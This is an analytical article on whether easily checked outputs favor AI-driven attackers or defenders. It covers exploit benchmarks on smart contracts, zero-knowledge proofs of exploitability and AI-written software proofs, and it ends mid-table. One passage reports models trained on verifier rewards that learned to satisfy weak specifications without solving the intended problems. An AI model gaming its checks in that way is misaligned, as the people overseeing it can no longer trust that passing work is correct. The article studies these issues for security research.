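Researchers who measure how well AI can attack systems almost always run the exploit, then automatically check for one effect that should be impossible.

| Check | What the machine looks for | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Crash detector | A memory access outside the permitted space | Whether an attacker could gain anything from it |
| Captured flag | A secret string that the organizers hid inside the target | Whether the agent broke in or got the string some other way |
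| Forbidden ability | An action that the program cannot normally perform | Whether the exploit would work on machines set up differently |
| Money moved | A higher balance in the attacker's account on a copy of a blockchain | Whether somebody would have stepped in on the real one |

AddressSanitizer, which Blain and Noiseux used for their memory errors, is a crash detector. It adds a test to the memory accesses in a C program and stops the program with a report when an access is out of bounds. Heelan, in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, used the third kind of check in January 2026. He asked AI agents to write exploits for a flaw in a small JavaScript interpreter that cannot open network connections. In one scenario, his test program waited for a connection that only a successful exploit could cause. If the connection arrived, the exploit had worked, so no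 human had to judge the result.

Heelan argues that an attack task can become a matter of computing budget if an AI can search for solutions by itself and has a fast, accurate way to check whether it has succeeded. He calls writing exploits the ideal case. He is less sure that this applies to the rest of an intrusion. An attacker who moves through a live network, keeps a foothold there or copies data out of it cannot rehearse the whole search on a private copy, and one wrong step may alert the defenders and end the operation.

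The check that comes closest to an attacker's real goal is whether an exploit can steal money. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold and transfer funds without a person approving each step. Its transactions are public, and researchers can copy the whole blockchain as it stood at a given moment and test a theft on the copy. In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, a benchmark built this way. Their project was part of Anthropic's fellowship program and MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers.

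The benchmark has 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each one, the agent gets the contract's source code, a private copy of the blockchain, the usual programming tools, and a million units of the blockchain's own currency, which is far more than most attackers have. It has an hour to write a script. The test runs the script and counts it as an exploit if the agent's balance rises by at least 0.1 units.

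The researchers ran ten AI models and let each try every contract eight times:

| Test | Contracts | Exploited | Simulated takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contracts, ten models together | 405 | 207 (51 percent) | $550.1 million |
| Only contracts that attackers exploited after the models' training data ended, best three models together | 34 | 19 (56 percent) | Up to $4.6 million |
| The same, Claude Opus 4.5 alone | 20 | 13 (65 percent) | $3.7 million |

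The large total is weak evidence that the models can find new attacks, because descriptions of the older thefts may have been in their training data. The later contracts are a fairer test, and the best models of a year earlier had exploited 2 percent of them, taking about $5,000. Xiao and colleagues calculate that the takings doubled every 1.3 months, but two contracts account for 92 percent of the money, so the success rate is the steadier measure of progress. They also found that the amount an exploit earned depended mainly on how much money the contract held and had almost nothing to do with how complicated the contract was.

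The researchers then looked for previously unknown flaws. They started with 9.4 million contracts deployed on one blockchain between April and October 2025 and kept the 2,849 that had published source code and were for tokens people were trading, with at least $1,000 available for trading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each made one attempt per contract and found the same two new flaws. In one contract, a function meant only to calculate rewards also credited the caller with tokens. The other let anybody collect fees that belonged to someone else.

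The two exploits were worth $3,694 in simulation. GPT-5's runs cost $3,476 in total, or $1.22 per contract on average, leaving an average profit of only $109 per exploit. The researchers consider the cost a rough upper bound, because attackers could skip unpromising contracts and the price of a given level of model ability keeps falling. Four days after the agents found the fee flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

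The researchers had to tighten the balance test before they could use it as a score. An agent can also make money honestly, for example by buying a token on one exchange and selling it for slightly more on another, so the 0.1 threshold stops agents from passing with tiny trades of this kind. The test also misses flaws that would let somebody freeze or destroy other people's money without gaining any. But the researchers could use the same test on 405 old contracts and 2,849 new ones without having to specify what any of them was for.

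### Clean rewards and who supplies the statement

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. Saghir argued in April 2026 that attackers have an ideal score and defenders do not. A working exploit scores 1 and a failed one scores 0, immediately and without dispute. His example for defense is an AI that reviews security alerts and reports "all clear". Nothing happens if the report is right, and if the AI has missed an intruder, nothing may happen until the stolen data turns up for sale months later. The evidence is also poor, because logs are incomplete and noisy, and skilled intruders alter them. He therefore expects AI to improve faster at attack than at defense.

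Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, states the general rule behind this. The easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI on that task, and he lists five properties that matter. A proof checker belongs in the comparison too:

| Property | Running an exploit | Checking a proof | Judging an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees on what is right | Yes, once somebody has chosen the forbidden effect | Yes, once somebody has written the specification | In principle, but the truth may never come out |
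| Fast to check | Usually | Usually | Sometimes months |
| Many checks at once | Yes, on copies of the target | Yes | Only in simulations |
| Low noise | Mostly, though a pass can have an innocent cause | Yes, as far as the specification says what people meant | No |
| Shades of success | Money taken, or success rate over many tasks | Conditions proved, or success rate over many tasks | Few |

So Saghir compares the attacker's easiest task to score with one of the defender's hardest. He is right about reviewing alerts, which is a large part of security work. But defenders also look for flaws in their own code, where they can use the same check as the attacker, and they can write proofs.

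Saghir considers training the alert reviewer against an AI attacker that knows what it did, as a way to give the reviewer a better score. He objects that such a defender learns only the attacks its opponent can invent, and in a simulation that differs from real networks, so its defense improves measurably but is never complete. Proofs are not limited to the attacks an opponent can invent.

AI systems have improved quickly at mathematics by training with proof checkers, which provide as clear a reward as a working exploit does. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), an MIT master's thesis supervised by Max Tegmark, lists several systems trained this way. DeepSeek-Prover improved by writing proofs that the Lean proof checker accepted or rejected. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, trained on the same principle, reached silver-medal level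 at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Tan then tried the method on software. He trained openly available models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves that a program meets a specification written next to it. The models got a reward when the verifier accepted a program, and in the first experiment the share accepted rose from 2.2 to 58.1 percent. Tan looked at the output and found that many specifications were weak and that the models had learned to satisfy them without solving the intended problem. Suppose a specification for sorting a list requires only that the result be in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, so the verifier correctly accepts the program.

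Tan removed the tasks with weak specifications and let the models retry after reading the verifier's error messages. On the remaining tasks, the share of accepted programs rose from 9.7 to 31.1 percent. The setups differ, so the two results do not measure the cheating exactly. They do show that training on a verifier works for software, and that the reward is only as good as the specifications supplied. The second obstacle Tan names is that models have far less verified code than formal mathematics to learn from. More computing can ease that shortage, since a model can produce its own examples for the verifier to check, but it cannot make a verifier detect what a specification omits.

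The two contracts with new flaws show the asymmetry that remains. The balance test caught both flaws without using any information about what the contracts were for. A proof would have needed a sentence specifying how each contract should behave, perhaps "calculating a reward changes nobody's balance" and "only the person the creator named can collect the fees". Trying to prove either of these short sentences would have exposed the flaw. But somebody had to think of them, and the developers who forgot the protection in the code could also have forgotten it in the specification.

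Mistakes in the test or specification also affect the two sides differently. An attacker whose test is too strict misses some exploits, and one whose test is too loose wastes an attempt and tries again. A defender whose specification is too weak gets a valid proof and believes the system is safe. Livshits expects this to be a common failure among people who let AI write their code, because they will click "accept all changes" when a tool asks them to confirm specifications.

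The attacker's advantage shrinks where one specification fits every program. Memory safety, for example, means the same thing in a web browser and in helicopter software. Livshits recommends building such general rules into the process that generates the code, so that the model cannot, for instance, produce an array access without a bounds check, and the developer has nothing to approve. The advantage is largest where the rule is specific to one program, such as a rule about who may collect a fee.

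Saghir's prediction that attack will improve faster also depends on models training on exploits, and there is little evidence that they do. Xiao and colleagues credit the gains on their benchmark to general abilities such as using tools, recovering from errors and completing long tasks. Tan reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities, had no explicit security training and that its skill came from getting better at understanding code. If that is right, rewards for ordinary programming matter most, and what a model learns from them is available to anyone who uses the model.

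## What attackers gain from checkable outputs

An attacker who gets an exploit from an AI model can check it by running it. The argument that checkable outputs favor defenders rests on the assumption that attackers need only this test, while defenders need a certificate, meaning evidence that a program can check before anyone relies on the product. That assumption fits some attackers well and others badly, depending mostly on how much a failure would hurt them.

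### Attackers who can afford to fail

In May 2026, Google's threat researchers reported a zero-day exploit, one that uses a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and linked it to a criminal group that had probably used AI to write it. According to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026), the exploit targeted a popular web-based tool for administering computers and let anyone with a valid password skip the second step of the login. The script included a severity score that the model had made up, but the wrong score didn't affect whether the script could get past the login.

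A criminal group that can attack many servers has little use for certificates. If the exploit fails on one server, the group tries the next. The payload, meaning the instructions that do the attacker's work after the break-in, also runs on somebody else's machine. If the attack crashes that machine, the owner bears the loss, although an extortionist has to leave something the victim would pay to get back. Speed also matters more than polish. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told Help Net Security that criminals have to alter their targets to extort money, which makes it hard to use a zero-day for long, so their best option is to deploy it quickly.

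A company that installs a new payroll program gives it authority over the company's bank transfers, and the program then has to handle whatever input arrives for years. The company therefore wants a claim that covers every input, while the criminals need only one input that works.

### The price of finding out by trying

A simple formula separates these cases. Suppose someone would otherwise use a product unchecked. Let *q* be the probability that the product is bad, and *L* what the user loses by relying on a bad one. A perfect check beforehand is then worth *q × L*. Some invented figures:

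| User | *q* | *L* | Value of a perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal trying an exploit on one of 10,000 servers | 90% | $0.10 | $0.09 |
| A spy with one chance to enter a guarded network | 40% | $500,000 | $200,000 |
| Someone buying an exploit from a stranger for $200,000 | 30% | $200,000 | $60,000 |
| A company replacing its payroll software with an AI's version | 5% | $2,000,000 | $100,000 |

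The criminal fits the premise, but the spy would pay twice as much for a check as the company would. The formula doesn't account for whether the user intends harm. Most attacks probably resemble the criminal's, since trying an exploit on many machines takes little effort, but a few attacks like the spy's could do more damage than thousands like the criminal's.

### Attackers who can't

Heelan raised the problem that a spy's failed attempt on a live network may alert the defenders. Testing on a copy avoids this, if the attacker can get one. Copies of a web browser are free, but a copy of a bank's internal network or a factory's control system is not for sale. The attacker can build an imitation, or write a formal model of the target and prove that the exploit works on the model, but both approaches depend on guesses about which versions and settings the target uses. A defender's proof also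 rests on assumptions about the machine, but the defender can inspect the machine to check them.

Some attackers also want to avoid unintended damage. A government that wants to stop one machine in a factory without affecting a hospital on the same network needs to know that its code does nothing on any other machine. Like the claims defenders want to prove, this one covers every case, and a proof could establish it given a precise enough description of the target machine.

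The same need arises when an attacker can't trust the AI that wrote the tool. Running the tool against a copy of the target shows whether it breaks in, but can't rule out that it also sends the stolen data to a third party or tampers with the attacker's own computer. Proof-carrying code would help here too, because anyone who runs an untrusted attack tool on their own computer is in the same position as the operating system that Necula and Lee wanted to protect.

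Easy checking saves time for attackers as well as honest researchers. In *AI meets Cryptography 2* (2026), Chaliasos and Pham describe how their company's AI auditor found a serious flaw in a cryptographic library. They treated the AI's report as a candidate for people to validate. Because it included a small working demonstration, a very quick manual look was enough for them to decide to share the finding with the library's maintainers. A criminal with the same report could have decided just as quickly to use it.

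### Proving that an exploit exists without showing it

Exploits are harder to trade, because a seller who shows one to a buyer has given it away, and a buyer who pays first may get nothing that works. Honest researchers face a similar problem with bug bounties, the rewards software makers pay for reports of flaws. In *Efficient Proofs of Software Exploitability for Real-world Processors* (2023), Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues explain that researchers often support a claim with a video of the target doing something that should be impossible, such as launching the calculator. But people can fake videos, and a video can't show that the software ran with the settings the bounty program specified. Researchers also worry that the software maker will cut the reward after seeing the exploit.

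A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. For example, suppose a seller claims to know how to color a large map with three colors so that no two neighboring regions match.

1. The seller colors the map in private and covers each region with a card.
2. The buyer picks one border, and the seller lifts the two cards beside it. The colors should differ.
3. The seller covers the map again and swaps the colors at random, so that all the red regions might now be blue. Then they repeat the procedure.

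A seller who has no valid coloring has at least one border with the same color on both sides. If the map has 100 borders, the buyer has at least a 1 percent chance of picking a bad one in each round, and a cheating seller passes 1,000 rounds less than once in 23,000 attempts. The buyer learns nothing about the coloring, because each round shows only two different colors in a random arrangement.

Cryptographers have known since the 1980s that they can do the same for any claim with a witness that a computer can check efficiently, and an exploit is such a witness. Modern systems replace the cards with cryptography. To prove that an exploit works, Green and colleagues list the state of the processor after every instruction and prove, without revealing the list, that:

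- each state follows from the one before by the processor's rules;
- every read from memory returns the value that the program last wrote there;
- somewhere in the list, the program does the forbidden thing.

For the message routine, the claim might be "some message makes this routine write outside its 64-byte buffer within 1,000 steps." The routine, the rule and the number of steps are public, and the message stays secret. Secrecy wouldn't help much here, since anyone who knew the flaw existed would soon find it in so short a routine.

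DARPA (2021) funded much of this work through a program called SIEVE, with the aim of letting a researcher convince a software maker that a flaw exists without losing the reward. In *Cheesecloth* (2023), Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues report what it cost them to prove three old flaws that the maintainers had long since fixed:

| Software and flaw | Program size (instructions) | Steps in the run | Time | Data exchanged |
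|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT graphics library, buffer overflow | 3,000 | 5,000 | 3 min 40 s | 845 MB |
| FFmpeg video library, buffer overflow | 24,000 | 79,000 | 1 h 22 min | 19 GB |
| OpenSSL, the Heartbleed leak | 340,000 | 1.3 million | 36 h 45 min | 460 GB |

The Heartbleed proof ran at about 10 steps per second. It revealed an upper limit on the length of the malicious request and some information about the kinds of instruction involved, but not which part of OpenSSL was at fault. A buyer might still object that a memory error is not always exploitable. Green and colleagues address that objection by working from the compiled program and proving the final effect. They tested their system on hacking-competition puzzles about a smart lock with a small, simple processor, and each proof showed that the secret input opened the lock. The system handled 216 instructions per second, and each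 instruction added 119 kilobytes to the proof. Solar Daily reports that a desktop PC checked proofs from this project in 23 to 256 seconds.

A dishonest seller can still mislead buyers with these proofs. Green and colleagues warn that a badly chosen claim can produce a valid proof that means nothing, much like a proof against a weak specification. A seller can also take advantage of chance. Many systems load a program at a random place in memory so that attackers don't know where to aim. If there are 256 possible places, a seller can run the exploit in private until it succeeds and then prove that run. The proof is valid, but the exploit works only about once in 256 attempts. A buyer can prevent this by choosing the place, but then the buyer and seller have to interact, so the seller can't simply post the proof on a website.

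Flaws in the proof software give attackers more opportunity. If a system releases money in return for a proof, an attacker can steal by forging one. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) mentions a forged withdrawal in September 2026 that cost a payment system called Payy about $1.9 million. Payy wrote its own part correctly, but the proof system underneath had a bug.

### Honest disclosure and the exploit trade

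Green and colleagues describe three honest uses. A researcher can send a proof to a bounty program, which puts the reward in escrow until the exploit arrives. If a software maker ignores a report, the researcher can publish the proof to warn customers without giving criminals the exploit. A published proof also gives users a credible reason to stop using software that nobody maintains. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs*, a 2025 survey of proof systems for blockchains, describes an equivalent for smart contracts, in which the state of the blockchain before and after the attack is public but the transactions that changed it stay hidden. The state after the attack might show, for example, that a contract's funds are gone. A valid proof means that the same transactions would work on the real blockchain.

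System owners could use such proofs too. FDD (2026), a Washington policy institute, proposes that companies prove to the government whether a particular vulnerability is present in their systems. It argues that companies withhold scan results because the government could lose them in a breach or a regulator could use them against the company.

The same proofs would let a criminal sell to another criminal. Green and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that their technique doesn't make it easier to find or use flaws and would only make exploit markets "more trustworthy and more easily monitored." But trust helps a market. Buyers who fear fraud pay less or stay away, and higher prices give more people a reason to look for flaws to sell. Monitoring might improve in one respect, since an investigator posing as a buyer would learn for certain which product had a flaw, though the proof wouldn't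 reveal the flaw itself.

It is uncertain how much such proofs would change exploit markets, since buyers and sellers have evidently found ways to deal with each other without them. A proof also doesn't stop a seller from selling the same exploit to ten customers, or guarantee that the flaw will last. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a researcher who reported a critical flaw in an online shop in April 2026 and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. If AI tools keep leading many people to the same flaws, hidden exploits will lose their value quickly.

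### Faster code and broken ciphers

Some checkable outputs, such as a faster version of an existing program, are neither proofs of safety nor exploits. A slow program might add up the whole numbers from 1 to *n* one at a time, and a fast one might compute *n(n + 1)/2*. A short proof by induction shows that they agree for every *n*, so anyone can replace the slow program with the fast one without trusting whoever found the shortcut.

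A proof that faster code gives the same results as the original is equally valid for code that scrambles passwords. A website scrambles a password once per login, so making this ten times faster matters little. A thief with a stolen list of scrambled passwords has to scramble billions of guesses to find the matches, and with the faster code can try ten times as many in the same time.

Mathematical attacks on ciphers can be even easier to check. Someone who claims to have found the secret key for a public key can prove it with a single signature. But no one has proved that any public-key cipher in wide use is safe from every efficient attack. Cryptographers instead prove that breaking a cipher would require solving some problem they believe to be hard.

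A public contest in 2026, ECDSA.Fail, produced a result of this kind with AI's help. A large enough quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve cryptography that authorizes Bitcoin and Ethereum payments, and contestants tried to reduce the resources needed for one calculation that the attack repeats. An automatic evaluator checked each entry and computed a score by multiplying the amount of quantum memory by the number of the most demanding operations. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) report in *ECDSA.Fail* that more than 100 participants and their AI agents had reduced the score by 86.1 percent by July 26, from 10.75 billion to 1.496 billion. A companion paper, *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026), states that human research "remained essential" and that the contest adopted a design that human researchers had published.

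Long and colleagues call the agents' outputs hypotheses until someone checks them, and the evaluator checked them without anyone having to trust an agent. It scored entries the same way whether a contestant wanted to steal coins or to find out how soon Bitcoin needs new cryptography. Knowing the resources an attack requires helps defenders decide how quickly to replace the old cryptography. But an attacker's product is easier to check in one respect, because it doesn't have to work every time. Long and colleagues adapted their best entry to the form that the full attack requires, and it gave the right answer on 99.8 percent of 100,000 random inputs. An attacker can run the calculation again after an error, but a bank could not accept encryption software that failed once in 500 uses.

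### Google's attempt to tell only defenders

Google had already tried to tell defenders what resources this attack would need without giving attackers the method. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (2026), Babbush and Neven of Google announced on March 31 that breaking the cipher would take about a twentieth of the physical quantum hardware that earlier estimates required. They withheld the improved design and published a zero-knowledge proof that they had it. They argued that unsupported claims can themselves damage confidence in a cryptocurrency, so outsiders needed a way to verify theirs. The proof covered the repeated calculation, but the wider estimate, that a machine could complete the attack in minutes, also depends on assumptions about future hardware.

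Within three weeks, the security company Trail of Bits had exploited bugs in Google's software to produce a proof that passed Google's own verification code, with better figures than Google's on every measure. It had made no advance in quantum computing. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims stand. In *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), Trail of Bits concludes that such proofs shift the need for trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and proof systems, rather than removing it.

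The improvement that Craig Gidney found at Google stayed secret for two months. He wrote in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that some people had objected to publishing it because it might help attackers more than defenders. On June 1 a French researcher, André Schrottenloher, published a design that needed similar resources. He had worked it out by combining ideas from Google's earlier papers. By late July the best contest entry scored about half of Google's figure, although the comparison is inexact because the designs do not have to do exactly the same thing.

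Gidney now thinks that researchers should publish their solutions rather than announce that they have a secret one. Announcing a secret solution draws people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. Criminals also learn whom to threaten for it. His situation is unusual because his team had already published the key ideas. Still, the first two effects would also apply to a software flaw, though the flaw that eleven people reported was found without any announcement.

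### Who needs trust and who controls the system

Checking therefore works the same way whatever its purpose, and only attackers who lose little when they fail can do without certificates. Any advantage to defenders must come from their circumstances. They give software lasting authority over their own data, so they need to trust it in a way that a criminal with 10,000 targets never does. Easily produced proofs most help people who lacked good reason to trust their software, including a great many defenders. Spies and exploit buyers are also in this group, and though they are probably fewer, they may gain as much or more from each certificate.

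Defenders have a firmer advantage because they control the system. An owner can find out exactly which build is running and decide when to replace it. An attacker's certificate applies to one build, so the owner can make it worthless by installing another. The owner's proof also applies to one build, but only the owner decides when that build changes.

Many owners can't use that control because they run devices that cannot take updates, or programs whose makers have gone out of business. On those machines, an exploit that has been proven to work will keep working until someone takes them offline.

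## How AI produces proofs about real software, and what failed proofs reveal

Owners who control their software can use a proof only if somebody has written one, and most existing programs have none. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a program verification company, reported that Anthropic's model Claude had written proofs about 123 open-source libraries. Other teams have used AI to prove parts of cryptographic and blockchain software. Failed attempts also matter to the dispute, because they can reveal flaws in the software, and attackers can attempt proofs too.

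### From fuzz tests to proofs about machine code

Many software libraries come with fuzz tests. A fuzz test is a short program that passes a string of bytes to one of the library's functions and checks whether anything goes wrong. A tool called a fuzzer runs the test repeatedly with different bytes. For the message routine with the two-byte length field, a fuzz test would treat the bytes as a message and report a failure if the routine crashed.

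RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* ("Hidden errors in software") describes how Anthropic and Theorem built on such tests:

1. Claude turns an existing fuzz test into a formal specification. The test already fixes which function to call, how to feed it and what counts as a failure.
2. Claude writes a proof that the compiled library meets the specification. The proof is about the instructions that a RISC-V processor, an open design, would run.
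3. Rocq, a proof checker that works independently of Claude, accepts or rejects the proof.
4. If Claude finds a bug, it repairs the code and writes a new proof for the repaired version.

The specification for the message routine might be:

*for every message m of at most 65,537 bytes, running the fuzz test on m causes no failure.*

An attempt to prove this would get stuck on the lengths 65,534 and 65,535, just as the hand-written proof did.

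This partly answers the objection that defenders need somebody to write a specification, since the libraries' developers had already written one for another purpose. But that specification is weak. Unless the fuzz test also compares results, a decompression library could produce the wrong output for every file and still satisfy it. Working on machine code has a clear advantage because nobody has to trust the compiler, and Chlipala's argument against takeovers depends on a proof about the code that runs.

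Claude's proofs cover 239 entry points, the functions that the fuzz tests call. The proofs total about 180 million lines, and a typical one has about 600,000, more than all of seL4's proofs combined in 2014. Length is a poor measure of difficulty here, because seL4's theorem requires far more of the code.

Claude also found hundreds of bugs that years of testing had missed:

- In a decompression routine, a counter could drop below zero and cause a write outside the permitted memory. This is the odometer effect in reverse.
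- An image decoder failed only on an input of almost 64 megabytes, and only with more than 2 gigabytes of memory available. Fuzzers seldom try such inputs because each run takes so long.
- One library read outside its permitted memory only after a particular sequence of file operations.
- The popular XML parser libexpat had a vulnerability.
- A logic error let users get around a restriction on loading files. This would not normally cause a crash, so either a fuzz test checked for more than crashes or Claude noticed the error while working through the code.

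AI can find large numbers of bugs without proofs. By May 2026, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws with Claude Mythos Preview, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). Proofs add the knowledge that no bugs of a particular kind remain.

Anthropic limits that claim to the properties, inputs and assumptions that each proof names. So far the method handles only single-threaded programs, in which no other part of the program can change the data between two steps. The programs must also be statically linked, meaning they contain all the library code they use. The proofs describe a model of Linux, which a real Linux system might not match in every detail.

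A proof about RISC-V instructions does not cover most servers and phones, which use other processor designs, but a bug in the source code usually appears on every design. The project's bug reports are therefore useful to owners and attackers almost everywhere, while its proofs so far apply to builds that few people run. RBC-Ukraine gives no cost for the project, so its account provides no basis for comparison with the person-years that seL4 took. Anthropic expects better models and the reuse of proofs to make verification much cheaper.

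### Translating Rust into Lean

Tests that look for crashes don't help much when the danger is a wrong answer that looks normal. Plonky3 and RISC Zero produce zero-knowledge proofs that a computer ran a program correctly, and one arithmetic mistake in either can undermine every proof it produces. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) describe in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* how their company, Runtime Verification, tried to prove parts of this software correct with funding from the Ethereum Foundation.

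The software is written in Rust, a memory-safe language, so the engineers first use Aeneas or Hax to translate a function into Lean. The translation makes possible failures explicit. For example, a subtraction becomes an operation that returns either a number or an error. The engineers then write a specification by hand or take it from a library of mathematical definitions. People and AI provers write the proofs, and Lean's kernel checks them all the same way.

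One of the functions helps to check that a long list of numbers comes from a polynomial of low degree. It does this by folding the polynomial *f* into one with about half as many terms. To fold *f*, split it into its even and odd powers:

*f(x) = e(x²) + x · o(x²)*

The folded polynomial is *e + β · o*, where *β* is a number that the prover can't choose. The program doesn't know the terms of *f*. It has two values, *lo = f(x)* and *hi = f(−x)*, and calculates:

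*(lo + hi + β · (lo − hi) · x⁻¹) · 2⁻¹ mod p*

This works because *lo + hi* is *2e(x²)* and *lo − hi* is *2x · o(x²)*. Take *p* = 17, *f(x) = 3 + 5x*, *x* = 2 and *β* = 4. Then *lo* is 13 and *hi* is −7, which is 10 modulo 17. Dividing by 2 means multiplying by 9, since 2 × 9 = 18, which is 1 modulo 17. The formula gives 6. Folding directly gives 3 + 4 × 5 = 23, which is also 6 modulo 17.

The engineers proved that the Rust version, which takes 13 arithmetic operations, gives the same result as the mathematical definition and never overflows. The theorem requires every input to be less than *p* and *p²* to be at most *2⁶⁴ − 1*, because otherwise the product of two inputs might not fit into 64 bits.

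That theorem is about a simpler version of Plonky3's function, which Klaus and colleagues wrote for 64-bit numbers. The original works with many kinds of numbers, and Aeneas cannot translate code that general. They consider the two versions equivalent, but the proof covers only the simpler one, so if they made a mistake in the rewriting, the proof would still be valid but might not apply to Plonky3's own function.

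The AI provers' contribution was small. In February 2026, Logical Intelligence's prover Aleph proved two theorems about the function that decides how far to fold in each round. Let *c* be the current size, *t* the final size and *m* the largest step allowed, with the sizes on a logarithmic scale. The function returns the smaller of *c − t* and *m*, or less if another input is due first. Aleph proved that the result never exceeds *m* or *c − t*. Both facts are obvious from the definition, so the work consisted of tracing the translated code through every possible error.

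The theorem about *c − t*, as printed in the paper, covers only rounds with no further input waiting. The code also satisfies the broader claim, but Aleph proved the narrower statement it received. Four more theorems about the same translation still contained "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

| | Anthropic and Theorem | Runtime Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Compiled RISC-V code | Rust source code, sometimes rewritten |
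| Source of the specification | Existing fuzz tests | Engineers and mathematical libraries |
| Author of the proofs | Claude | Engineers, with two theorems by Aleph |
| Strongest kind of result | No failure on any input that the conditions allow | Same result as the mathematical definition |
| Taken on trust | The models of the processor and of Linux | The rewriting, the translation into Lean and the Rust compiler |

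The translation is a serious item on that list. Klaus and colleagues mention an independent analysis that found differences between Hax's translations and what the Rust code does, and they used Hax only for simple functions where they trust it. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), from the same critic, also reports flaws in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, the company that maintains Hax. Cryspen published a reply. The Ethereum Foundation's list of what readers have to trust in its proofs about SP1, a similar system, includes the translation tools, the official description of RISC-V and the theorem statements.

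### How much the models do alone

Galois, a formal methods company, was surprised by how good Claude's programming agent had become at proofs. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an expert reports that the agent could complete many complex proof steps by itself but needed a human to manage the project.

Klaus and colleagues found a similar division of labor in 2026. The AI provers reliably handled simple arithmetic and program branches, but engineers still had to choose the algebraic facts, find the loop invariants and decide what to assume about outside components. Necula had named invariants as the main difficulty almost thirty years earlier. The 2026 evidence is thin, consisting of Aleph's two theorems and some informal experiments.

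Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, is more optimistic. It says general-purpose agents such as Claude and OpenAI's Codex can now often supply invariants, even for C++ code. One of its proofs took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025. The company guesses that agents could now do more than 95 percent of that work, cutting the time to less than a week, but it has not repeated the proof to check. It also reports that agents often take days to finish a proof but need little supervision.

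A 2026 evaluation tested Claude's agent on CLEVER, a benchmark of small programming problems in Lean. The model has to write a specification from an English description, then a program and a proof. According to ScienceToStartup's summary, Claude wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8 percent of the problems, and the benchmark's scoring also accepted those for 81.3 percent. The scoring checks whether each specification is equivalent to a reference. A reasonable specification can fail this check, for example if the description doesn't settle what the program should do with an empty list. So even for an exercise of a few lines, deciding whether the specification is right can take human judgment.

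The benchmark doesn't show how well the models handle large programs. In mathematics, though, they can now produce large proofs. Claude has formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, and Anthropic says that humans gave only occasional high-level instructions. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together well. The agents succeeded after moving to a shared platform for such projects.

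This was possible partly because there was already an agreed statement to prove, which software lacks. Fermat's theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for centuries. In *Cyber Defence*, the journalist Cade Metz lists several companies that hope to build on AI's success in mathematics to produce software without bugs, including Logical Intelligence, OpenAI and a startup called &Truth. He notes that somebody first has to write such a statement for each application.

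### What a failed proof tells an owner and an attacker

A proof attempt can fail because the code has a bug, because the specification requires something the code was never meant to do, or because the prover isn't good enough. When the code has a bug, the attempt often yields a counterexample, like the length 65,534 in the message routine. Defenders can use the counterexample as a bug report, and attackers can use it as the first step toward an exploit.

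Attackers can attempt the same kind of proof on any program they can get. Anthropic and Theorem's method works on compiled code, so in principle attackers don't need the source. If the developers haven't published a fuzz test, attackers would have to write one, but that is a small task for a model that can write the proof.

| How the attempt ends | The owner | An attacker |
|---|---|---|
| With a counterexample | Can repair the flaw | Can try to turn it into an exploit |
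| With a complete proof | Can rely on the property while this build is running | Learns to look elsewhere |
| With neither | Has spent the money and still doesn't know | Has spent the money and still doesn't know |

A complete proof can save an attacker some time, because an attacker who knows which parts of a program are proved can go straight to the others. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports that fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib exposed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the unproved code that the library needs to run. But the attacker's benefit is small compared with the owner's lasting protection.

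The owner also has to work longer than an attacker, fixing each flaw and retrying the proof until it succeeds, which may take many rounds. An owner who stops partway has removed some flaws, but has no more assurance about the rest than a good code review would give.

### How Monad's developers found flaws

Category Labs has described several rounds of this process in detail. To run fast, Monad's computers agree on the order of transactions before executing them. They decide whether to accept a transaction based on balances from three blocks earlier, so the sender's account may be empty by the time the transaction runs. As of June 2026, if the sender then can't pay the fee, execution of the block aborts and the whole blockchain stops. A similar failure halted another blockchain, Sui, in May.

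Monad's design therefore reserves 10 MON, the blockchain's currency, in each account for fees. With some exceptions, it cancels any transaction that would spend the reserve on something else. The property that Category Labs wanted to prove is:

*Every transaction that the network accepts can pay its fee when its turn comes.*

The engineers began with a written design in 2025, before any code existed. The design checked only the balance of the account that sent a transaction. But some users let a smart contract act for their account, so a transaction from Bob could trigger a contract that emptied Alice's account, including its reserve. The engineers found this flaw while trying to prove the property, and extended the check to every account that a transaction changes, except smart contracts. In June 2026 they asked Claude Opus 4.8 to review the original design. It missed this flaw but found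 another that the team had already found.

They found the next flaw in a proposal to let users choose the size of their reserve. After a user raised it, there was a period in which the network could accept a transaction that would be unable to pay. Category Labs gave this design to several models:

| Model | Asked only to review the design | Working with proofs |
|---|---|---|
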